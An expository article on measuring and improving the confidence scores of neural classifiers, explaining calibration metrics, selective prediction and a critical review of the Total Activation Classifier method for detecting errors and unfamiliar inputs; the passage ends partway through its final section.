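# Training models to know what they do not know by constraining their internal representations

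## What a confidence score should tell, and how it is measured

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. It also gives each answer a confidence score, which people tend to read as the probability that the answer is right. The score is often too high, and it can be far too high on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a warning would help most. Engineers can rescale the score after training, or train several networks and compare their answers. They can also constrain the network's internal representations during training, so that familiar inputs produce a recognisable pattern of activity, while unfamiliar inputs and inputs the network is likely to misclassify depart from that pattern.

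A representation is the vector of activations that one layer computes for an input. Each layer takes the vector from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last layer turns the final representation into one real number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function then converts the K logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

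p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest value, 0.67, is the usual confidence score. A language model applies the same function to the logits for its whole vocabulary when it produces the next word. It can also state its confidence in words, which is a different kind of score. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes the network already has, so "none of these" gets no probability unless someone adds it as a class.

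### Why a high softmax value means little far from the training data

In the simplest case, a classifier chooses between two classes using one measurement. Softmax then depends only on the difference z between the two logits, and the probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose a linear classifier separates large fish from small ones by a rescaled length x, the small fish in the training set cluster around −1 and the large ones around +1, and training gives z = 2x. A typical large fish, at x = 1, gets a probability of 0.88 of being large. At x = 3 the probability is 0.998, and at x = 10 it is 0.999999998, even though no fish in the training set was close to that length and the value is most likely a typing error. The probability keeps rising because it depends on how far the input is from the boundary between the two classes, not on how far it is from the training data.

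Although deep networks are not linear, many behave like the fish classifier once an input is far enough out. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and applies one linear formula in each. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a ray. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, every logit changes linearly with α. The logit with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, so the softmax value for its class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided no two classes have the same linear part in any region.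 Two classes would hardly ever share one in a normally trained network.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Measurements still show too much confidence on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its top probability averaged 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer is wrong.

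Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising any confident answer on or near them. Average confidence on the house numbers fell to 0.26, but it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data. Scaling up noise images could still make the retrained network overconfident, although reaching 99.9% confidence now took a median factor of 45, up from 8. They also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits fade with distance from the training points, approaches equal probabilities for all classes far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a guarantee for ordinary networks with an extra class, which comes to dominate the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

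Softmax confidence can still be useful for ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, even when it is badly wrong as a probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Yet in a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the digit received the higher confidence about 90% of the time. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports scores between 75% and 99% on the same kind of test across image datasets and architectures, and calls the result surprising because softmax has no obvious mechanism for registering missing knowledge. The ranking weakens when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's part-of-speech tagger, trained on newspaper text, had an average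 confidence of 93% on weblogs, and it gave the newspaper example the higher confidence in only 61% of random pairs, where chance is 50%.

### Calibration, error detection and out-of-distribution detection

So whether a confidence score is good depends on the job. There are at least three, and discussions of "uncertainty" often run them together.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

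P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Error detection requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection requires that familiar inputs score higher than inputs from a source or class the training data did not cover.

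Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks, but people confuse them because errors and unfamiliar inputs overlap. A badly written 4 that a digit classifier reads as a 9 is an error on an ordinary input. A photograph of a dog in snow may be unfamiliar to a network trained only on dogs on grass, yet the network may still label it correctly. A Greek letter has no correct answer for a digit classifier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counts four research fields that work on detecting failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. It also objects to the habit of testing only on inputs whose true label has changed, since in most applications failures also come from inputs that look different but keep their label. A method's success in one of these fields is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in the others.

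### The measures

Three invented models make the differences visible. A company receives 1,000 messages, of which 900 concern billing, and each model labels 900 messages correctly.

- The frequency model ignores the text. It returns "billing" with a confidence of 0.90 every time.
- The sorting model gives a confidence of 0.953 to 850 messages and 0.60 to the other 150. It is right on 810 of the 850 and on 90 of the 150.
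- The inflated model gives the same answers as the sorting model, but with 0.99 in place of 0.953 and 0.85 in place of 0.60.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the commonest measure of calibration. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often fifteen of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

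ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

The inflated model's ECE is 0.85 × 0.037 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.069. The sorting model's ECE is zero because its scores of 0.953 and 0.60 match its accuracy in each bin (810 out of 850 and 90 out of 150). The frequency model's ECE is also zero because its constant score of 0.90 matches its overall accuracy, even though that score cannot separate mistakes from correct answers. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, reject ECE as a training loss because a predictor that ignores its input can minimize it. A smaller defect is that overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, so ECE depends somewhat on where the bins fall.

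A proper scoring rule avoids the first problem. It is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, and it is strictly proper when nothing else reaches the same minimum. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is an example. If an event has true probability q and a model states p, the expected loss is

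q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, and it vanishes only at p = q. The second term remains even when p = q, and it is small when q is close to 0 or 1. So a model can also lower its Brier score by separating safe cases from doubtful ones, which the frequency model never does. The Brier score for the event "this answer is right" is 0.090 for the frequency model, 0.085 for the inflated model and 0.074 for the sorting model. With many classes, the Brier score usually sums the squared differences over all classes. The other standard example is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is also the usual training loss for classifiers, where it is called cross-entropy.

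Detection is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, which is the measure used earlier for the digits and the noise. Error detection compares a right answer with a wrong one, and OOD detection compares a familiar input with an unfamiliar one. In the sorting model, 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have the high score. A right answer therefore scores higher than a wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the two tie with probability 0.42, and the AUROC is 75%. The inflated model also gets 75%, because it ranks the answers in the same order. The frequency model gets 50%,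 because every pair ties.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it can make a detector look better than it is when positives are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the base rate into account. Their digit classifier misclassified 1.7% of the test images. The AUROC for detecting these errors was 97%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, was only 48%.

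### What rescaling can repair

The inflated model is easy to correct with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. T is chosen to minimise the log loss on labelled data that the network did not train on, and a T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. When Guo and colleagues applied this to a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, its ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. They also found that modern networks were much worse calibrated than LeNet, an older, smaller network with five layers and an uncorrected ECE of 4.85% on the same data.

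Their explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and after that it can only reduce its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the log loss on test data rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give overfitting as the classical explanation for why a proper scoring rule causes overconfidence in training and cures it afterwards, since a network with millions of parameters can overfit and a correction with one parameter hardly can. They add that results on heavily overparametrised models suggest a more complicated picture.

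Temperature scaling does not change how well a two-class model's confidence detects errors. The confidence of such a model is 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|/T)), which rises with |z| for every positive T, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. With three or more classes, temperature still never changes the order of the classes for one input, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves every prediction. But it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Logits of (1, 0, −9) give a top probability of 0.73 and logits of (1.8, 0, 0) give 0.75, but at T = 2 these become 0.62 and 0.55. The effect on detection seems to be modest in practice. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, tested temperature scaling across eight training methods and describe its effect as mild at best.

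Rescaling also does little for unfamiliar inputs. A finite T only slows the growth of the logits along Hein and colleagues' rays, so confidence still approaches 1. Fitting T also relies on the held-out data coming from the same distribution as later inputs, so a model calibrated on last year's messages may be poorly calibrated on this year's. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier large comparisons in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data shifted.

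### The value of a model that may decline

ECE and AUROC both leave out what the score is for. In many applications the model can decline, and a person or some safe default takes over. Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, proposed measuring a model by what it earns under this arrangement. A right answer counts 1, declining counts 0, and a wrong answer counts −ω:

V = (correct − ω × wrong) / all inputs

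One number, ω, is enough because only the differences in value between the three outcomes matter. If a right answer saves 5 dollars, a wrong one costs 20 and declining costs nothing, ω is 4. If declining also costs 5 dollars, because an employee has to deal with the message, a wrong answer is only 15 dollars worse than declining and a right one is 10 dollars better, so ω drops to 1.5. The more declining costs, the lower ω is. At ω = 0 the model might as well always answer, and V is plain accuracy.

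With ω = 4, a model that answers all 1,000 messages and gets 900 right has V = (900 − 4 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.50. The sorting model can instead decline the 150 messages with the low score, of which it would have got 60 wrong and 90 right. That leaves 810 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so V rises to (810 − 4 × 40) / 1,000 = 0.65. Declining 150 messages at random would have removed only about 15 errors and lowered V to 0.425, so all of the gain comes from using the score to choose which messages to decline.

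When is a single answer worth giving? If it is right with probability p, its expected value is p − ω(1 − p), which is above zero only if

p > ω / (1 + ω).

For ω = 4 the limit is 0.8. Calibration matters here because the rule depends on the true probability, while the model supplies only a stated one. The inflated model gives a confidence of 0.85 on its 150 doubtful messages, so an owner who follows the rule accepts its answers. Only 60% of those answers are correct, so each one yields 0.60 − 4 × 0.40 = −1.0 on average.

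| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for errors | V, declining below 0.8 | V, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 0.090 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.074 | 75% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Inflated | 0.069 | 0.085 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Casati and colleagues stress that, as the last column shows, recalibration that keeps the order of the scores adds nothing to V once someone has used labelled data to find the best threshold. For the inflated model, that search would show that it should decline below, say, 0.9. Calibration is still convenient and somewhat safer, because the threshold follows from ω alone and nobody has to search for it again when ω changes. A poor ranking is a more serious fault. No threshold or rescaling will raise V above 0.50 for the frequency model at this ω, and if ω rises above 9, its owner does best to switch it off.

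Because ω differs between applications, Casati and colleagues suggest plotting V against it. If one model's curve lies above another's throughout, that model is the better choice however harmful errors are. *Constraining Representations Yields Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) uses these curves to compare confidence scores, and reports error detection and the detection of unseen classes separately. Casati and colleagues also list limits of the formula. Some mistakes are worse than others, an uncertain prediction can still be useful as a suggestion, and many errors together may do more harm than the sum of their individual effects because customers leave.

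V also depends on which inputs are in the test set. Suppose another 100 messages arrive on a subject that none of the model's classes covers, and the sorting model gives them all its high score. All 100 are errors, so V falls from 0.65 to (810 − 4 × 140) / 1,100, or about 0.23, even though the results on the original 1,000 messages are the same. A test set with only familiar inputs would not have shown this drop, which is probably the best practical reason to treat OOD detection as a separate task.

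### Averaging many networks, or looking inside one

Using more than one network is a well-established way to get better scores. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five, that differ in their random starting weights and sometimes in their training settings. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on afterwards, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different predictions. With either method, disagreement can be measured as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks both give 50:50 on a two-class question, the difference is zero, and the uncertainty may come from noise in the data. If one network gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average is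 again 50:50, but the difference is one bit. The uncertainty measured by this disagreement is called epistemic. It comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with more data.

Ensembles are hard to outperform. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz trained classifiers on 266 classes of the large image collection ImageNet and held back another 266 as unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers were one of the two best options, along with a single network that processes several images at once. But an ensemble of five networks needs five times the memory and computation of one, and Monte Carlo dropout has to run the network many times for each answer. Liu and colleagues consider this prohibitive for many real-time uses. They also point out that averaging does not remove a fault that all members share, so if every network is confident far from the data, the average is too. Methods that constrain a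 single network have to be compared with ensembles, and their main advantage is that they need less memory and computation.

There is a theoretical case for them too. Liu and colleagues ask what a classifier should predict if nothing at all is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs and one wants the smallest loss in the worst case. For the Brier score and the log loss the answer is a mixture:

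prediction = P(familiar) × learned prediction + P(unfamiliar) × equal probabilities for all classes

With ten classes, a learned probability of 0.99 and a 20% chance that the input is familiar, the right output is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.28. The worst-case assumption that all classes are equally likely for an unfamiliar input is harsh. As Liu and colleagues concede, it is reasonable for a network trained on trucks to favour "truck" when first shown a pickup truck. Still, the formula shows that an ordinary softmax classifier, which provides only the learned prediction, lacks an estimate of whether the input is familiar.

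One could try to get that estimate from a normally trained network by measuring how far a new input's representation is from those of the training inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this procedure has errors no refinement can remove. It detects unusual representations, but an input from a new source may not have one. Often only a few dimensions of the representation would distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, and a network trained only on familiar data typically cannot be used to identify those dimensions. Ordinary training may even map quite different inputs to nearly the same point, which is called feature collapse.

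The objection also applies to constrained networks, since they are usually not trained on unfamiliar data either. But their designers can constrain how the network represents inputs instead of leaving this to chance. Liu and colleagues require the network to preserve distances, so that an input far from the training data stays far from it in the representation. Monteiro and colleagues fix a pattern of activations for each class before training starts and train the network to reproduce it across its layers, so that the distance to the nearest valid pattern can serve as a confidence score. In both designs, this training makes it possible to check whether an input is familiar by examining the network's internal representations.

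## Assigning each class a fixed activation pattern

In an ordinary trained classifier, some groups of units respond more strongly to one class than to another. Because these patterns arise on their own, they may not be regular enough to check a new input against. Monteiro and colleagues therefore designed the total activation classifier (TAC) to impose them. TAC assigns each class a fixed string of zeros and ones, called the class code, and training pushes summed activations in several layers towards the code of the correct class.

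### How an input becomes a distance

TAC assigns each of the K classes a fixed code of L random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network has to produce L numbers to compare with these codes. In an image network, a layer's output is a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one feature is present at each position. TAC divides a layer's maps into equal groups, called slices, and adds up all the activations in each slice. A layer with 160 maps and 16 slices yields 16 sums, each over ten maps and every position. Joining the sums from several layers gives the activation profile a = (a_1, …, a_L), and each layer's sums are compared with their own section of the code.

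TAC predicts the class whose code C_k is nearest to the profile. The distance to that code, with a minus sign, is the confidence score:

prediction y = the k that minimises D(a, C_k)

confidence = −D(a, C_y)

The default for D is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all L positions. Between two codes, this equals the Hamming distance, the number of positions where they differ.

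A toy example with three classes shows what the score adds. The classes' eight-bit codes are A = 11001010, B = 10110001 and C = 01100111, and the profile values lie between 0 and 1.

| Profile | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (.9, .8, .1, .2, .9, .1, .8, .1) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| (.6, .5, .5, .4, .5, .4, .6, .5) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

TAC labels both inputs A. The first profile is a good match, while the second is hardly better than no information at all, since a profile of 0.5 in every position is 4.0 away from every code. Yet one can easily turn these distances into a misleading probability. Softmax applied to −D/τ, with the scaling parameter τ at 0.1, gives the second input

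exp(−36) / (exp(−36) + 2 exp(−40)) = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−4)) ≈ 0.96

for class A. The softmax value depends only on the gap of 0.4 between the distances, and a small τ magnifies that gap. (At τ = 1 the same input would get 0.43.) Only the absolute distance, 3.6 against 1.1, reveals the poor match.

### Two losses and why TAC needs both

Monteiro and colleagues train with two losses. The first treats each position of the code as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the average log loss over the L positions:

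L_bin = −(1/L) Σ_l [C_l log σ(a_l) + (1 − C_l) log(1 − σ(a_l))]

Here C is the code of the true class y. The second loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, with distances in place of logits:

L_ce = −log [exp(−D(a, C_y)/τ) / Σ_k exp(−D(a, C_k)/τ)]

In the toy case, suppose both inputs belong to class A and the profiles are the values after the sigmoid. L_bin is 0.15 for the first input and 0.60 for the second, compared with 0.69 for guessing. L_ce is nearly zero for the first and 0.04 for the second. So L_ce is close to zero once the right code is slightly nearer than the others, while L_bin keeps pulling the second profile towards its code.

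This difference matches what happened in training. L_bin alone produced very close matches when it worked, but it needed unusually large learning rates (above 1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10), which made training unstable, especially with 1,000 classes or more. L_ce trained with common settings, but the resulting distances were less useful as confidence scores. Monteiro and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum,

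L = α L_bin + β L_ce,

and found that α = 1 and β = 10 worked consistently well, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) close to zero.

They remark that the two losses share their minima, so adding them involves no real trade-off. This seems right with the L1 distance, but it exposes a small problem with the confidence score. Suppose the code has a 1 in some position and the sum there is 4. The sigmoid of 4 is 0.98, so L_bin is near its minimum. Raising the sum from 1 to 4 adds 3 to the distance from every code, which leaves L_ce unchanged. But because the right code is also 3 further away, a strong and correct response lowers the confidence score unless the distance is computed after the sigmoid. The published formulas use the sums themselves. The distances plotted for CIFAR-10 also run from about 50 to well above 100, although a profile with values between 0 and 1 can be at most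 48 away from a 48-bit code. In that experiment, at least, the score probably reflected both how poorly the profile matched the code and how large the sums were. This matters little if all familiar inputs overshoot by similar amounts, and a cosine distance, which ignores the length of the profile, would largely avoid it.

### The debt to error-correcting output codes

The codes and the nearest-code rule come from error-correcting codes, a much older technique for sending messages over a noisy line. The sender adds redundant bits so that the receiver can still identify the message after a few bits flip. Dietterich and Bakiri applied this idea to classification in the 1990s as error-correcting output codes (ECOC). Each class gets a binary code, and each position in the code splits the classes into two groups. In the toy case, the first position separates A and B from C, and the second separates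 A and C from B. A separate binary classifier learns each split, and the decoder picks the class whose code best matches the classifiers' outputs.

If the closest two codes differ in d positions, the right code remains the nearest as long as fewer than d/2 of the binary answers are wrong. The toy codes are 6, 5 and 5 apart, so the decoder can correct two wrong answers. One-hot codes, which have a single 1 in the position of the class, are always 2 apart however many classes there are, so a single wrong bit can produce a tie. Since every misclassification requires at least d/2 wrong answers out of L, the overall error rate is at most 2L/d times the average error rate of the binary classifiers. For codes that are half their length apart, this factor is 4.

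The guarantee is weak because it allows for the worst case, in which the wrong answers all fall on the same inputs. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, get a much stronger result by assuming that independent Gaussian noise disturbs the log-odds of each binary classifier. The L − d positions in which two codes agree cannot help to choose between the two classes, so only the other d count. The evidence in them grows in proportion to d. Independent noise partly cancels, so it grows only in proportion to √d. As a result, the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, is at most

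(K − 1) exp(−κd)

under mild conditions, where κ depends on the noise and on how clear-cut the input is. For one family of equally spaced codes Kumoi and colleagues derive the exact rate of decay as the number of classes grows. If the true probabilities of the two leading classes are 0.5 and 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the rate is (ln 3)²/8, or 0.15 for each unit of distance. Ten more units of distance would then cut the excess error by a factor of about 4.5. They also prove a converse. If the codes of the two most probable classes stay close together, the excess error cannot vanish, however long the codes are.

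Earlier ECOC defences against manipulated inputs trained an independent binary classifier for each position of the code. TAC instead gets the code from slices of one network's activations, which takes much less computation. It also spreads the code over several layers and uses the distance to the nearest class code as a warning.

Taking all the bits from one network has a drawback under the older theory, because the exponential gain depends on independent errors. Kumoi and colleagues show that when noise affects a whole class, making it look too strong in every position at once, the effective distance between codes reaches a limit and longer codes stop helping. Many of a neural network's mistakes seem to be of this kind. If a cat in a blurred photograph looks like a dog, the slices in the dog code are likely to respond together, and the profile may closely match the wrong code. On real image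 features, Kumoi and colleagues found that the excess error fell as the minimum distance grew, but with larger numbers of classes it levelled off at a moderate distance.

### How far apart the codes can be

Monteiro and colleagues argue that if the codes are long enough, it is easy to choose them so that every pair differs in more than L/2 positions. A network would then have to make many mistakes at once to change its prediction. A short counting argument shows how far this is possible.

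Take any one position of the code and suppose z of the K codes have a 0 there. The number of pairs that differ in this position is z(K − z), which is at most K²/4. Over all L positions, the distances therefore add up to at most LK²/4. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the average distance is at most

(L/2) × K/(K − 1)

and the smallest distance cannot exceed the average. This is the reasoning behind the Plotkin bound of coding theory. With many classes, K/(K − 1) is barely above 1, so there is hardly any room above L/2. Since distances are whole numbers, "more than L/2" means at least (L + 1)/2, and inserting this gives K ≤ L + 1. The limit is attainable for some lengths. Hadamard matrices, square tables of +1 and −1 in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions, give L + 1 such codes once one deletes a constant column. When L is even the limit is tighter still, at L/2 + 1 or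 fewer codes.

Random codes do not reach these limits. Two random codes differ in L/2 positions on average, with a standard deviation of √L/2, so somewhat less than half of all pairs differ in more than L/2 positions. The table shows both calculations for the code lengths in the experiments, with the last column estimated from the binomial distribution.

| Data and network | Classes | Code length L | L/2 | Upper limit on the smallest distance | Smallest distance in a typical random table |
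|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 10 | 48 | 24 | 26 | about 16 |
| HWU64, RoBERTa | 64 | 208 | 104 | 105 | about 79 |
| CLINC150, RoBERTa | 150 | 208 | 104 | 104 | about 76 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | about 437 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1,000 | 3,328 | 1,664 | 1,665 | about 1,530 |

So for CLINC150 and for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, no choice of codes could have put every pair more than L/2 apart. Monteiro and colleagues are right that a large enough L makes this possible, but they use random codes, which in every row almost certainly include at least one pair no more than L/2 apart.

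The method does not depend on it. The smallest distance between the CIFAR-10 codes is 16, so a code can still be identified with seven wrong bits. The shortfall also shrinks, relative to L, as the codes get longer. By a standard bound on the tails of the binomial distribution, 887 random bits are enough to put all pairs of 1,000 codes at least 40% of their length apart with a probability of 99%. Monteiro and colleagues considered Hadamard matrices, which would have put every pair exactly L/2 apart, but decided against them because the lengths would have to be powers of two. That restriction is stricter than necessary, since constructions exist for many other multiples of four, including all the lengths in the table. They did not compare random with evenly spaced codes, so it is unknown whether even spacing would have improved the confidence score.

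### Training from scratch, and adding TAC to a finished network

Monteiro and colleagues tested whether a network can match such codes by training a WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from random weights. They divided each of three layers, with 160, 320 and 640 feature maps, into 16 slices and took a sum from each slice, giving L = 48. On a randomly drawn test image, the squashed profile matched the code closely. The largest gap was about 0.4 in the earliest layer, below 0.1 in the second and about 0.03 in the last. A larger gap in the earliest layer makes sense, since the network has done less computation by that point to tell the classes apart.

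TAC reduced accuracy slightly, from 95.6% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.0% to 98.6% on MNIST. However, the distance was better than the output layer at detecting images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause an error. The AUROC rose from 93.7% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 80.8% on MNIST. TAC also made training harder. When Monteiro and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels for the MNIST images, those with TAC reached the same low error as those without it but took far longer.

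They therefore recommend adding TAC to a classifier that is already trained. Each layer that contributes to the profile gets its own projection, a small network of one to five fully connected layers, and TAC slices and sums the projections' outputs. The two losses train only these projections, and the original network stays frozen. The classifier keeps its original predictions and softmax confidence, and TAC adds a second prediction and a second score. Training the projections for a text classifier took a couple of hours on one GPU.

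For text, Monteiro and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019 that they first trained to recognise a user's intent from a sentence. The three datasets were HWU64 (64 kinds of command for a virtual assistant), Banking77 (77 kinds of request to a bank) and CLINC150 (150 classes of request on many subjects). The projections read 13 layers, with 16 slices each. For images they used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, again with 13 layers but with 256 slices each. TAC's own predictions were slightly more accurate than those of the frozen classifiers:

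| Dataset | Frozen classifier | TAC on top of it |
|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| Banking77 | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| CLINC150 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet | 80.0% | 80.6% |

The add-on version departs from the idea in the paper's title, because the frozen network's representations do not change and TAC constrains only what the projections compute from them. If feature collapse has occurred in all 13 layers of the frozen network, no projection can undo it. The add-on is closer to a probe, a small model trained to read information from another model's representations. All the text and ImageNet results that follow come from this version, so they are weak evidence of what happens when the constraint shapes the classifier itself.

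### Detecting errors

On three of the datasets, Monteiro and colleagues compared TAC's distance with the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, and DOCTOR, all simple statistics of the frozen classifier's output layer. They report AUROC and a detection rate, which is the share of cases caught at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal.

| Dataset | Measure | Max. softmax | DOCTOR | Max. logit | TAC |
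|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWU64 | AUROC | 89.39% | 89.39% | 89.36% | 89.25% |
| HWU64 | Detection rate | 81.43% | 81.43% | 80.12% | 83.25% |
| CLINC150 | AUROC | 90.56% | 90.56% | 91.36% | 93.25% |
| CLINC150 | Detection rate | 82.77% | 82.96% | 82.66% | 85.70% |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 80.74% | 80.91% | 53.69% | 89.41% |
| ImageNet | Detection rate | 73.63% | 73.69% | 52.75% | 81.64% |

TAC has the highest detection rate on all three datasets, but its AUROC on HWU64 is 0.14 points below that of plain softmax. The two measures can disagree because the detection rate is calculated at one threshold and AUROC across all of them. The figures have no error bars, so the small differences on HWU64 are best treated as a tie. TAC's lead of about two points on CLINC150 is more encouraging, though its variation is also unknown.

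The large gap on ImageNet needs careful reading because the main baseline, the maximum logit, is near chance there. Monteiro and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found it to be state of the art at detecting unseen classes. It may do badly here because adding 5 to every logit raises the maximum logit by 5 but leaves the softmax output unchanged. Ordinary training does not fix this offset, so it can vary from image to image for reasons unrelated to correctness. The fair comparison is with softmax and DOCTOR, and TAC still beats the better of them by 8.5 points, which is the strongest result in the paper.

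The version of TAC that achieved the largest gain, on ImageNet, did not compare activations across layers. On the text data, the score was the L1 distance over the full profile, but on ImageNet Monteiro and colleagues used cosine similarity and only the deepest of the 13 layers because that worked better. They report making these choices on held-out validation data, which is sound practice. On CLINC150, single layers before the last detected errors best, which supports looking beyond the last layer. The practical advice is to start with L1 and the full profile, then check on one's own data which layers and which distance work best.

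A comparison with last-layer ECOC supports the same conclusion. Monteiro and colleagues trained an ensemble of binary classifiers on the final representation of the same frozen networks. On ImageNet it detected errors slightly better than TAC, with an AUROC of 90.06% and a detection rate of 83.5%, but its accuracy was only 74.4%. On the text data it was clearly worse in both respects, with an AUROC of 86% on HWU64 and 83.5% on CLINC150. Poor training of the ensemble is likely part of the reason, because it classified only 73.6% of the HWU64 sentences correctly, while the frozen classifier reaches 92.6% from the same final representation. The text results therefore do not show that the other layers are essential. Adding L_ce raised the ensemble's HWU64 accuracy to 85.2% but lowered its AUROC to 83.1%.

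The paper also measures how useful the scores are for deciding when to decline to answer, using Casati and colleagues' value V for a range of error penalties ω. For ImageNet, Monteiro and colleagues split the validation set into five parts, chose the best threshold on four and measured V on the fifth. TAC had the highest value over a broad range of ω. They claim more generally in the abstract that TAC "strictly improves" the value of models that may decline, but in the appendix they conclude from the curves for HWU64 and CLINC150 that the best score depends on ω and on the data. The differences on text are small in a related measure, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs answered. Softmax and TAC respectively reach 93.76% and 93.65% on HWU64, 94.54% and 94.70% on CLINC150, and 87.49% and 89.49% on ImageNet.

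### Detecting classes the network never saw

CLINC150 contains a class of requests that fit none of its other categories. Monteiro and colleagues left this class out of training and then used the distance to separate its requests from those in the classes used for training.

| Score | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the representations | 96.55% | 91.51% |
| Maximum logit | 97.00% | 91.78% |
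| TAC, L1 distance | 97.28% | 92.82% |

TAC comes first, but by 0.28 points of AUROC and about one point of detection rate. With one dataset and no error bars, this shows that the distance is competitive and not much more. The figures also belong to the best-performing of several distances, although the choice mattered little as long as it was not L∞, the largest gap in any single position. L∞ did badly because nearly every input, familiar or not, has at least one position with a loose match. (For altered MNIST images, L∞ had been the best choice.)

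The other two scores already had AUROCs of at least 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. Sentences that fit no category are also fairly easy to recognize as unfamiliar. The paper includes no harder test, such as one with unseen classes that closely resemble the known ones or new photographs from a different source.

TAC is weak against deliberately manipulated inputs when the attacker has full access to it. One standard attack cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 2.4%. In *Monitor your models with Total Activation Classifiers*, a later article for a general audience, Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that attackers succeed once the module is exposed.

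### Whether adding TAC can only help

Monteiro and colleagues write that adding TAC to a classifier "can only improve" any confidence score already in use. This is true in one sense. The frozen classifier keeps its predictions and its old score, so anyone who finds the new score useless can ignore it. Someone who knew the best rule for combining the two scores could also never do worse than with either score alone.

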